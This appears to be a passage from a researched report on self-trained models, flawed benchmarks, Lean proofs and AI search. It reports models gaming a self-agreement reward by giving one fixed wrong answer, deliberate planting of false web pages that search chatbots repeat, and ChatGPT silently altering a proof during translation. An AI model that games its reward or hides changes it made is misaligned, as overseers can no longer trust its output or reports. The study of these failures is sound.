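Most questions have no such checker, and an easy substitute is a majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards the attempts that match it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the standard justification, which assumes that each attempt is independently right with a probability above one half. A large enough majority is then almost certainly right. If the chance per attempt is 60 per cent, 25 votes produce a correct majority about 85 per cent of the time, but if it is 40 per cent, the figure is about 15 per cent and more votes lower it further.

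A model's average accuracy doesn't show that the model is above that line on some questions and below it on others. In the invented example below, the right answer is the most common one on 70 per cent of the training questions.

| Most common answer at the start | Share of questions | Right attempts before training | After training on the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 60% | near 100% |
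| Wrong | 30% | 30% | near 0% |
| All questions | 100% | 51% | near 70% |

Average accuracy rises from 51 to about 70 per cent without any new information. The model now answers more consistently, which helps on questions it mostly got right before. On the remaining questions, it has lost the correct answers it used to give nearly a third of the time. A checker would have selected those correct answers for training, and accuracy on both groups of questions could have approached 100 per cent.

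*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows mathematically that if training rewards the answer that was most likely at the start, that answer's probability converges to 1, even if it is false.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained a model by majority vote on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on three competition sets it hadn't trained on. At its best, the model's average score was about double what it was before training, but longer training could make performance collapse.

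The table explains the gain but not a collapse on new problems, which seems to happen because the model finds an easier way to agree with itself. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models trained this way put the same wrong answer where the training program reads the final result. A model that answered "7" to every question would always agree with itself and earn the full reward. The damage was fairly narrow, since the reasoning above the answer stayed largely intact and scores on coding and general knowledge hardly changed. Rewarding a model for its own confidence caused a different collapse, shrinking its output to a small set of words.

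When systems also write their own questions, their self-made labels can become less accurate over successive rounds of training. R-Zero trains a questioner and a solver against each other, and VisPlay does something similar with images. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the estimated accuracy of VisPlay's labels fell from 72 to 61 per cent over three rounds, and R-Zero's fell from 79 to 63 per cent. Some of the decline is due to harder questions, since the questioner improves too, rather than to errors reproducing themselves, but the solver still trains on the wrong labels.

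Self-training can improve a model for a few rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a model for images and text that trained without any outside data. Its score in visual mathematics rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising in the fifth, when it reached 56.6 per cent. Five rounds are too few to rule out a later collapse.

Researchers have tried to delay the collapse without adding outside information. One approach rewards the model for varying its answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if such a reward treats all answers alike, it leaves their ranking unchanged. It can keep the right answer from disappearing, but it can't make that answer overtake a more common wrong one. Other methods compare the model's answers across different wordings of a question, or intervene when minority answers start to vanish. The survey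 *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

A small outside signal can help. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, a small set of problems with known answers was enough to tell when to stop training, which preserved the peak performance. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the model that writes the questions a few human examples to imitate and mixes human-written problems into the training.

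### When the tests are wrong

A test suite's rules are fixed, but people have to write them. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects. One set of tests fails before the fix and should pass after it, while another checks that the rest of the program still works. Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

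OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many of the remaining problems were flawed too. It describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 82 of them (59.4 per cent).

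In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests checked for details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail for choosing another name. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1 per cent had other faults.

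The audit covered problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up about 16 per cent of the 500. Because of this selection, the audit mainly found tests that were too strict. Tests so lenient that they let wrong code through are more dangerous for a loop, and they would show up among the problems that models passed. More generally, models sometimes pass a test without doing the task it is meant to measure, and training on the test result then rewards them for it.

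OpenAI also found that the models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning showed that it recalled a parameter from the software's release notes. All the leading models in the study could reproduce parts of problems or their solutions from memory. Passing a test therefore no longer showed that a model could do the work, even though the tests still ran by the same rules.

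Correcting the benchmark took 18 months, a long time in AI development. OpenAI recommended replacing it with a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. NeuronFeed reports that a later OpenAI audit also found serious faults in about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

### When a valid proof proves something else

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement is the one people care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and it has no known proof. If a translator wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes", Lean would accept a one-line proof, since every even number above 2 is 1 plus an odd number.

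A subtler mismatch arises when a model corrects an error while translating a written proof into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a Lean version of the faulty polynomial proof. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation without flagging the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the formal proof valid, but the written argument was still wrong, so anyone who took the Lean file as confirmation of that argument would be misled.

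The same kind of gap appeared in a much larger case, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI released the solution on 8 September 2026. It took 88 hours to find and 17 more to formalise and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Four weeks after the release, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the Lean code did not match the paper. In one lemma, the paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and it is proved by a different calculation. A bound on pressure also has a different form and proof in the Lean code.

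Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models produced two distinct proofs. So the main theorem probably stands, but people still need to read the parts of the paper that later work might borrow. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so people can still check a particular translation carefully.

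A kernel also can't check whether an idea is new or who deserves credit for it. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for every result. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

Despite these limits, a kernel can protect a shared library from invalid proofs. One project on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lets AI agents contribute proofs and admits only those the kernel accepts. Its developers claim not even a hostile agent could poison the library. The claim is plausible for invalid proofs, but an agent could still add a true theorem under a misleading name.

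### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, along with an announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results, drawn from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the groups and special cases for another 27 per cent.

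About 42 per cent of the main results, or roughly 156 of the 372, came with a Lean proof. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives the figure for manuscripts as 162 of 722, or 22 per cent. This share is lower because many groups of manuscripts include companion papers and alternative proofs that OpenAI did not formalise. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said about half of the results were published without full verification. OpenAI warned that some unformalised results might contain errors.

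Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that two others depended on the same construction. OpenAI withdrew all three. One mistake had affected three manuscripts before publication, and a checker prevents this kind of compounding if the papers go through it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a single outdated citation.

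It isn't clear who found the sign error. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. An audit by OpenAI's own staff or models would be weaker evidence of how quickly outsiders can check such papers.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks most of the results will prove correct or fixable but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the majority without a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell also suspects that more errors will emerge. The papers are also hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician at Monash University writes that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of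 the high-profile results, and its answer was that the proof was a serious hallucination. This contradicted the output of another model from the same company, and only a formal proof or an expert could settle which was right.

Even the formalised results needed a check that the formal statements matched the original problems. Nobody had confirmed this as of 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues. Infobae's account of 29 November still gives 42 per cent formalised and three withdrawn, and gives no figure for how many results outsiders have confirmed. The first withdrawals took one day, but after seven weeks of scrutiny there was still no public count of confirmed results. A low number of withdrawals could mean that the papers are sound, or that few people have managed to read them.

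A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was checked much faster. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, which he had developed with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean with only a four-page explanation. ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* reports that several proof checkers had accepted it by the next day. Two independent tools had also confirmed that its statement of the hypothesis matched the standard definition in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* predicts that mathematicians will spend months working out what the proof can teach them.

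The speed came from a single statement that the community had already written and agreed on. Many of the 372 results concern specialised questions, for which somebody first has to write the correct formal statement. On Lean's own leaderboard for AI systems, people likewise review each new problem, and a program checks the submitted solutions.

When reviewers have neither an agreed statement of a result nor a readable proof, they can withhold the result until they trust it. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI left the 1,147-page proof with five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Withholding the proof prevents later papers from building on any mistake in it, but also prevents other people from checking it.

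### How much ordinary knowledge a rule can check

A program that applies fixed rules can settle a claim only if someone can state the claim precisely and the program already has everything needed to decide it. Much of mathematics qualifies in principle, as do many properties of software. In ordinary writing, too, a program can confirm that nine hours is 540 minutes, that the figures in a table add up, or that a quoted sentence appears on the cited page.

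None of this shows how long the gadget's battery lasts. A rule could compare the claim with a database of test results, but the result would be only as reliable as the measurement behind the entry. Empirical research and most claims in news, history and medicine also depend on observation, testimony or judgement. For these, formal checks can catch errors in calculation and quotation but not a false premise.

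Better models will probably somewhat extend the range of claims that fixed rules can check, because they make it easier to translate claims into formal language. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to anything that people can definitely test. Understanding AI suggests the models' ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. On either view, checking a claim about battery life still requires someone to run the battery down.

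## AI search that cites AI-written pages

In September 2025 Lily Ray, a specialist in search rankings, asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the latest news in her field. Ray recalls in *The AI Slop Loop* that it described a new "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system and explained what kind of writing the update rewarded. No such update existed. Google stopped naming these updates years ago, and many colleagues would have messaged Ray if a real one had gone out. Perplexity cited two posts from search-marketing agencies' blogs, and Ray judged that AI had written both and made up the update. Months later ChatGPT and Google's AI search still described the update as real.

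Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, planted a false claim on purpose, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He wrote on his personal website, which gets little traffic, that technology journalists love competitive hot-dog eating and that he had come first in a contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating it. (Anthropic's Claude did not, according to the BBC article that Ray quotes.)

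Ray, who had given Germain the idea, ran a similar test in January 2026. She published an AI-written article about another imaginary Google update. The article claimed that Google had approved the update between slices of leftover pizza. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, repeated the story within a day, although her website was the only source for it. ChatGPT repeated it too, but with a caveat that it didn't match Google's formal announcements. By the time Ray deleted the article, other sites had copied it and it was appearing in people's news feeds.

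A later attempt at the same trick failed. A Business Insider reporter announced that she had won a more recent hot-dog contest in Paris, but the AI search tool still named Germain as champion. Germain guesses that this happened because more pages repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, the article debunking the claim counted as support for it.

### Faster than retraining

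Nobody retrained a model between the time these pages appeared and the time the false answers did. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, points out that such errors spread as fast as search engines crawl, or automatically collect, new pages. Once a page is in the index, the search tool can fetch it for the next person who asks.

A single page also has much more weight in a search answer than in a training set, because a model trains on a large part of the internet but answers a search question from a handful of documents. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) counted 396,188 citations in answers to 651 questions between June and September 2026. On average, ChatGPT cited 2.0 different pages per answer and Gemini cited 10.1, so one bad page could be half the evidence ChatGPT showed for a claim.

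Delay is therefore a bigger problem here. With the invented growth factor of 1.2 and one cycle per day, an error left uncorrected for a month would multiply by 237. Most claims spread far more slowly, because a cycle is complete only when somebody publishes a new page based on the answer. For topics that automated websites cover, though, a cycle of a day or two is realistic. During Google's real update in March 2026, Ray found AI-written articles listing its winners and losers before the update had finished.

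The same speed can help correct errors. If a search company drops a false page from its index, the page stops influencing answers, and no model has to be retrained.

### How many cited pages are AI-written

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, ran an AI-text detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions. The detector classified 38.9 per cent of them as AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7 per cent in June, including pages that mixed human and AI text. In June the share was 45.8 per cent for questions that compare products, places or people, and 27.5 per cent for more general ones, such as how to improve personal branding.

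Another audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), found a much lower share, classing about 16 per cent of the pages cited by four systems as AI-generated. The figure was 27.8 per cent for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7 for Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT.

The choice of questions explains part of the gap. Most of Druck and Smith's questions ask for the best of something, and marketers write pages to answer such questions. But even for their general questions, 20.6 per cent of the pages ChatGPT cited in January were AI-written, nearly three times the other audit's figure. The two audits also classed pages differently, and mixed pages may account for much of the rest of the gap. Graphite, the search-marketing firm that employs Druck and Smith, had reported that AI-written articles mostly don't appear in ChatGPT. The true share for ordinary questions is probably well below 40 per cent, but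 even by the lowest estimate, about one in fourteen of the pages ChatGPT cites is AI-written.

### When a model retrieves its own answers

Druck and Smith simulated what happens when a model reads articles based on its own earlier answers. Each run starts with one question and the real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it. In every round, the model writes ten answers from its current references and expands at least one of them into an online article. These articles become references for the next round.

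One question was who the best streamers on Twitch, a live-video site, currently are. At first GPT-5.2 gave ten different answers. Kai Cenat was in all ten, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. By the fifth round, every streamer was in either all ten answers or none. xQc was in all ten, and Ninja, who had often appeared in the early answers, was in none. When the researchers ran the same question nine times, different streamers remained each time.

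Druck and Smith count a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers list exactly the same items. General questions don't produce lists, so they use GPT-5.2 to compare ten of the 45 pairs of answers and count the question as collapsed if all ten pairs are paraphrases. They ran three versions of the simulation, which differ in how the new articles enter. The table gives the share of questions that had collapsed after the first round (before any self-authored article was present) and at the end. The model is GPT-5.2 Chat, which ChatGPT used at the time.

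| Version | What happens in each round | Comparison questions (101) | General questions (57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, 10 rounds | New articles replace every reference | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One, 20 rounds | One new article replaces one original page | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search, 30 rounds | One new article joins a pool, and a search tool picks the ten most relevant passages | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

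The search version is the most realistic, because new articles have to compete with the original pages. A larger set of search runs with the standard GPT-5.2 gave similar results, collapsing on 74 per cent of 742 comparison questions and 83 per cent of 102 general ones. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested only in the Replace One version, also collapsed in most runs. Across all versions and models, 1,216 of 1,528 runs (79.6 per cent) ended in collapse. About 8 per cent already met the definition of collapse after the first round, so feedback was responsible for somewhat less than the full 79.6 per cent.

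In a control run without self-authored articles, the answers varied only as much as random sampling would produce, so asking the same question repeatedly was not the cause.

After one self-authored article had replaced a reference, 22.8 per cent of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 28.7 per cent after such articles had replaced every reference. The model cited self-authored articles at a rate of 38.9 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for AI-written pages in the original set and 7.4 per cent for human-written ones. Some of this difference reflects quality as GPT-5.2 scored it, since the self-authored articles answered the question more directly. With eight quality scores held constant, self-authorship still added about 26 percentage points to the citation rate, while AI authorship in general added nothing.

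The model may favour its own articles because of their style, or because they give the answer it would have given anyway. The effect on the loop is the same either way, and Druck and Smith say their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Żatuchin finds the same ambiguity in a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models favoured background text they had written themselves. Such text restates what the model already learned in training, so the preference could just reflect agreement with its content.

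Answers also exaggerate what most references have in common. Druck and Smith found that an item generally appears in more of the ten answers than of the ten references, and that this effect levels off once about five references mention the item. An item in half of the references can therefore end up in almost every answer, and the next article repeats it.

The simulation adds no new human-written pages after the start, because Druck and Smith wanted to avoid guessing how many to add. Such pages are the main thing that could slow this process. With ten original pages, about three quarters of the pool in the search version is self-authored by the end. On the real web, people would keep publishing their own lists of streamers, and there would be many more pages on a popular question. The researchers say they haven't shown that this collapse is already happening in commercial systems. They work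 for a company that sells advice on appearing in AI answers, which gives them an interest in the subject, although they have published their raw data.

Collapse in this study means loss of variety, which isn't the same as error. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because ten identical answers to those may be correct. But the models weren't just settling on the strongest candidates, since even items in all ten answers at the start disappeared about 7 to 10 per cent of the time. In a run on the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* went from appearing in every answer to appearing in none.

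### Stable accuracy with fewer independent sources

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured accuracy directly. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a public collection of search questions, and used Google to gather ten web pages for each. GPT-5-nano wrote 20 more pages per question, each combining some of the originals into a polished article full of search keywords. The researchers added these to the originals one at a time, until AI-written pages made up 67 per cent of the pool.

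The study compared two ways of choosing the top ten results. One was BM25, a standard keyword method that scores a page by how many of the question's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The other was GPT-5-nano itself. In a second experiment, the added pages were deliberately misleading. To make each one, a model wrote a clickbait article without seeing the original pages, then replaced names and numbers with plausible false ones.

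| When 67% of the pool is synthetic | Keyword ranker | AI ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Polished AI pages in the top ten | 81% | 80% |
| Polished AI pages among the cited sources | 87% | 82% |
| Answer accuracy, before and after polished pages | 68.2% → 67.7% | 68.4% → 70.2% |
| Misleading pages in the top ten | 19% | 0.1% |
| Misleading pages among the cited sources | 0.5% | 0% |
| Answer accuracy, before and after misleading pages | 68.2% → 65.6% | 68.4% → 67.9% |

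A random choice would have filled 67 per cent of the top ten with polished AI pages, so both rankers favoured them, though not overwhelmingly. The preference was stronger when half of the pool was synthetic, with AI pages taking 68 per cent of the places with the keyword ranker and 76 per cent with the AI ranker.

Accuracy held steady because the polished pages were good summaries. An AI judge found the right answer in 67 per cent of them, against 52 per cent of the originals, presumably because each one combined several pages. But the 20 new pages contained no new observations. At best, they repeated what the ten originals reported, along with anything GPT-5-nano had learned in training.

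An accuracy score can't detect this loss, since it only compares each answer with a known one. An answer about the gadget's battery gets the same score whether the ten pages behind it rest on ten tests or one. The difference matters when the single test was faulty, or when a software update shortens the battery life and a new measurement is outnumbered by nine copies of the old one. A test set with fixed answers contains few such cases.

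The AI ranker's success against misleading pages is encouraging but hard to interpret. A language model can compare a claim with what it learned in training, whereas a keyword score barely changes if someone swaps one date for another. But the judge found the right answer in 38 per cent of the misleading pages, and the AI ranker excluded almost all of those too. A ranker that screened only for truth would have let more of them through, so the AI ranker may have reacted to the pages' clickbait style or to their weaker match with the questions.

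Knowledge from training also can't help check a claim about something new. A language model had no earlier record of hot-dog contests among technology journalists that could contradict Germain's page. The ranker would probably also do worse against false claims that language models tend to make, since different models make many of the same errors.

Even the keyword ranker kept most of the misleading pages out of the top ten, and the model that wrote the answers cited hardly any of those that got in, but accuracy still fell by 2.6 percentage points.

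### Do rankers favour AI text?

In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers, which rank pages by similarity of meaning instead of shared words, place AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. They called this source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes it to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. AI text has low perplexity, and according to the paper, retrievers wrongly score text as more relevant because it is predictable.

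The bias has replicated, but only in retrievers trained on MS MARCO. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found it in four such retrievers, then tested versions without that training. On a set of scientific claims, the retriever Contriever, before this training, ranked the correct human-written passage first for 27.7 per cent of queries and its AI-written counterpart first for 22.7 per cent. Training on MS MARCO reversed the preference, changing the figures to 24.0 and 31.0 per cent. Other retrievers without the training favoured AI text on one dataset and human text on another.

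A larger comparison points the same way. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages favoured AI text on every dataset, though a few of the differences were small enough to be chance. The other eight gave mixed results.

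Huang and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and use slightly more specific words than the rest. A retriever can therefore raise its training score by favouring those features, whatever the question. This also benefits AI text, which has the same features. The evidence that fluency is the main feature is weak. Its correlation with the retrievers' scores was never stronger than −0.033, and when Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retriever's own network, it agreed with relevance only about as often as chance. The training data seem to be responsible, but it is still unclear which features matter.

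Xion and Nejdl also found that training a retriever on AI-written passages gave it a strong preference for AI text. If search companies retrain their rankers on a web with more AI writing, the rankers could also come to favor AI text, which would raise the growth factor for AI-written errors.

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which keyword search did not consistently favour either AI-written or human-written pages. Yu and colleagues' keyword ranker did favour AI pages, but the model that wrote those pages had put the right keywords in them.

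After a search engine ranks pages, the answering model also curates by choosing which of the retrieved pages to use. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), the preference for AI text disappeared when models answered factual questions from documents. A controlled test by Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, supports this. They gave four models Wikipedia pages for 2,391 questions, either in the original text or in one of 13 altered versions, including AI paraphrases and summaries. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the altered page still contained the answer. Once the researchers accounted for that, the models showed no preference for AI-written versions.

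*User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of Google's AI Overviews in live search by Kakimov and colleagues, using questions about topics such as health and money. The Overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. The paper doesn't report the size of the effect, and a difference in quality between the documents could explain it.

AI text probably has an advantage in some search systems, depending on how developers train the ranker. Google and OpenAI don't publish how they train theirs, and none of these experiments shows that false AI pages spread faster than true ones.

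### Counting independent sources

Ten citations look like strong support, but their value depends on how closely the errors behind them are related. The formula that Kohli used for panels of AI judges applies to pages too:

effective sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For measurements such as battery life, we can calculate how many independent sources a group of pages is worth from the variance of their average. If n pages have unrelated errors with variance v, their average has variance v/n. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1) × r times as large, so the n pages are worth n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Ten pages with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent sources.

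| Pages | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.1 |

Adding pages hardly helps once the correlation, r, is high. The effective number of independent pages cannot exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5, any number of pages counts as at most two independent ones.

How the assistant combines the pages also matters. Suppose it retrieves ten pages, of which two report separate tests and eight copy a third test. The eight copies make 28 of the 45 possible pairs perfectly correlated, so the average correlation is 0.62 and a simple average of the pages is as informative as 1.5 independent sources. If the assistant traced the copies to their origin and weighted each test equally, the average would be as informative as three independent sources, twice as many.

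The formula assumes that all the pages are equally accurate, and nobody has measured r for the pages that AI search cites. Independent sources can also all be wrong. If three testers each dim their screens, they will all overstate the battery life, and counting their pages won't reveal the error.

Some cited pages also come from companies that stand to gain from the answer. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that 64 per cent of ChatGPT's citations went to brands' own websites, compared with 17 per cent of Gemini's. A company's page can be the best source for its opening hours, but it is weak evidence that its product is the best. Search Engine Journal cites a study by the software firm Ahrefs in which "best of" lists made up nearly 44 per cent of the pages that ChatGPT cited, and some companies had ranked themselves first.

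### Tracing a claim to first-hand evidence

An assistant could easily have caught the imaginary Google update by checking the agency blogs against Google's announcements, because Google announces its real updates and had not announced this one. Ray saw GPT-5.4 do something similar when she asked about the March 2026 update. The model went through six rounds of reasoning, added the names of two specialists she trusts and restricted some searches to their pages. This is one observation from one question, and OpenAI reserved GPT-5.4 for paying subscribers at the time. Ray estimates that 94 per cent of ChatGPT's users were on the free version, which ran a weaker model.

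Tracing is harder when no first-hand record exists, as with a hot-dog contest that never happened. An assistant can still detect that a claim comes only from a single personal website, and then either say so or decline to answer. This works even if nobody knows whether the claim is true. Google told the BBC that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such "data voids".

The rule needs to count origins, though, because the false update appeared on two blogs and counting pages would not have stopped it. A drawback is that a strict version would also hide the first measurement of a gadget's battery life until somebody repeated it, since that measurement has only one source.

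Readers rarely trace sources themselves. *User First Intelligence* cites a finding that, on pages with an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits. Most tracing will therefore have to happen before the answer appears.

### Limiting self-written sources

Druck and Smith suggest removing AI-written pages from search results, reducing near-duplicates or instructing the model to preserve variety, but they tested none of these measures. Their results suggest that a general ban on AI text would be misdirected, since ordinary AI-written pages had no unusual influence on the answers. By their figures, such a ban would remove about 43 per cent of ChatGPT's references for these questions, including many accurate pages.

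A filter would also have to be almost perfect. By Graphite's measurements, detectors miss about 2 per cent of unedited AI articles. If companies publish 50 such articles based on a model's answer, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent, and one was enough to collapse nearly a quarter of the comparison questions. If someone asks ChatGPT for the best streamers and writes up the list in their own words, detectors and labels on AI content would both miss the article because a person wrote the text.

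Another option is to compare each page with the answer the model would give anyway and limit how many close matches the model can use. This targets the right pages, but it can also limit accurate ones, because a page may match the model's answer simply because both are correct. Druck and Smith acknowledge that real consensus is hard to tell apart from copying. Where the origin can be found, counting one vote per origin would handle this better, since separate tests that agree would keep their full weight.

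Developers have more evidence for changes to the ranker. Huang and colleagues reduced source bias by choosing training examples in which the irrelevant passages were as polished as the relevant ones, and by removing the part of the retriever's scoring that tracks polish. Both methods take away an advantage that could help errors spread, though neither removes the errors themselves. In Druck and Smith's search runs, answers collapsed less when the search tool returned shorter passages, perhaps because a short passage seldom contains a complete answer.

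### Outside audits of accuracy

The New York Times commissioned the company Oumi to audit Google's AI Overviews. According to Search Engine Journal, Oumi ran 4,326 tests with short factual questions whose answers were known. The Overviews were right 85 per cent of the time with the Gemini 2 model and 91 per cent with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that weren't fully supported by their linked pages rose from 37 to 56 per cent.

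So the answers became more accurate while the citations became less useful for checking them. Gemini 3 may have relied more on what it had learned in training and added links afterwards, though the reported figures don't show this. (Both Ray and Search Engine Journal calculate that a 9 per cent error rate means tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That assumes every Google search produces an AI Overview and is as difficult as the test questions.)

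Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split the Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0 per cent of them, most often because the pages left the point out. This is much lower than Oumi's 56 per cent, but Oumi assessed whole answers, so an answer with five claims fails its test if a single one lacks support. The websites that the Overviews cited were more credible than the others on the first page of results, but claims with more credible sources were no more faithful to what the pages said.

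Both types of audit would have missed the incidents that began this section. A check of claims against cited pages would pass the hot-dog answer, because Germain's page contains exactly what Google repeated. A check against known answers can catch a false claim only if the test includes the question, and nobody writes a test question about a Google update that never took place. To find such errors, auditors would have to sample the questions people are currently asking and send the answers to specialists, as happened by accident when Perplexity gave its answer to Ray.

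Audits of that kind would be independent and reasonably quick, but the auditors couldn't remove other people's pages. Ray could take down only her own false page. She publicised the false update soon after she saw it, and Perplexity's chief executive referred her post to his head of search. When she wrote her account months later, the invented articles were still in the index and AI systems were still citing them.

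## An invented disease in chatbots and medical papers

After Ray deleted her invented Google update, copies remained on other people's websites, and nobody was responsible for removing them. In medical publishing, some people are responsible for catching and correcting errors. Staff screen papers before they go online, other researchers review them, and a journal can retract a paper by publicly declaring that readers should no longer rely on it.

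An experiment that began in 2024 ended up testing all of these checks. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid disease called bixonimania and published false reports about it. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how information gets into language models. Nobody had used the word before, so any later mention of the disease must lead back to her team.

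| Date | Event | Weeks since the first blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2024 | The team publishes its first blog post | 0 |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes the disease as real | 4 |
| 26 April 2024 | The first fake study goes online | 6 |
| 6 May 2024 | The second fake study goes online | 7 |
| 27 November 2024 | A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cites the second study | 37 |
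| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper | 106 |
| 10 April 2026 | The host of the second study withdraws it | 108 |

### Before the studies were online

According to To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), Copilot described bixonimania as an interesting and relatively rare condition on 13 April 2024, 13 days before the first fake study went online. If the date is right, a few blog posts and scattered mentions elsewhere were enough for Copilot to present the disease as real. Osmanovic Thunström had expected them to be too few to matter. Many accounts suggest instead that the fake studies led chatbots to treat the disease as real. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, for example, reports that chatbots were describing it within weeks of the studies' appearance.

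She had designed the experiment around Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers use for training data. Four weeks is very little time to collect new pages, train a model on them and release it, so Copilot probably found the posts through live web search.

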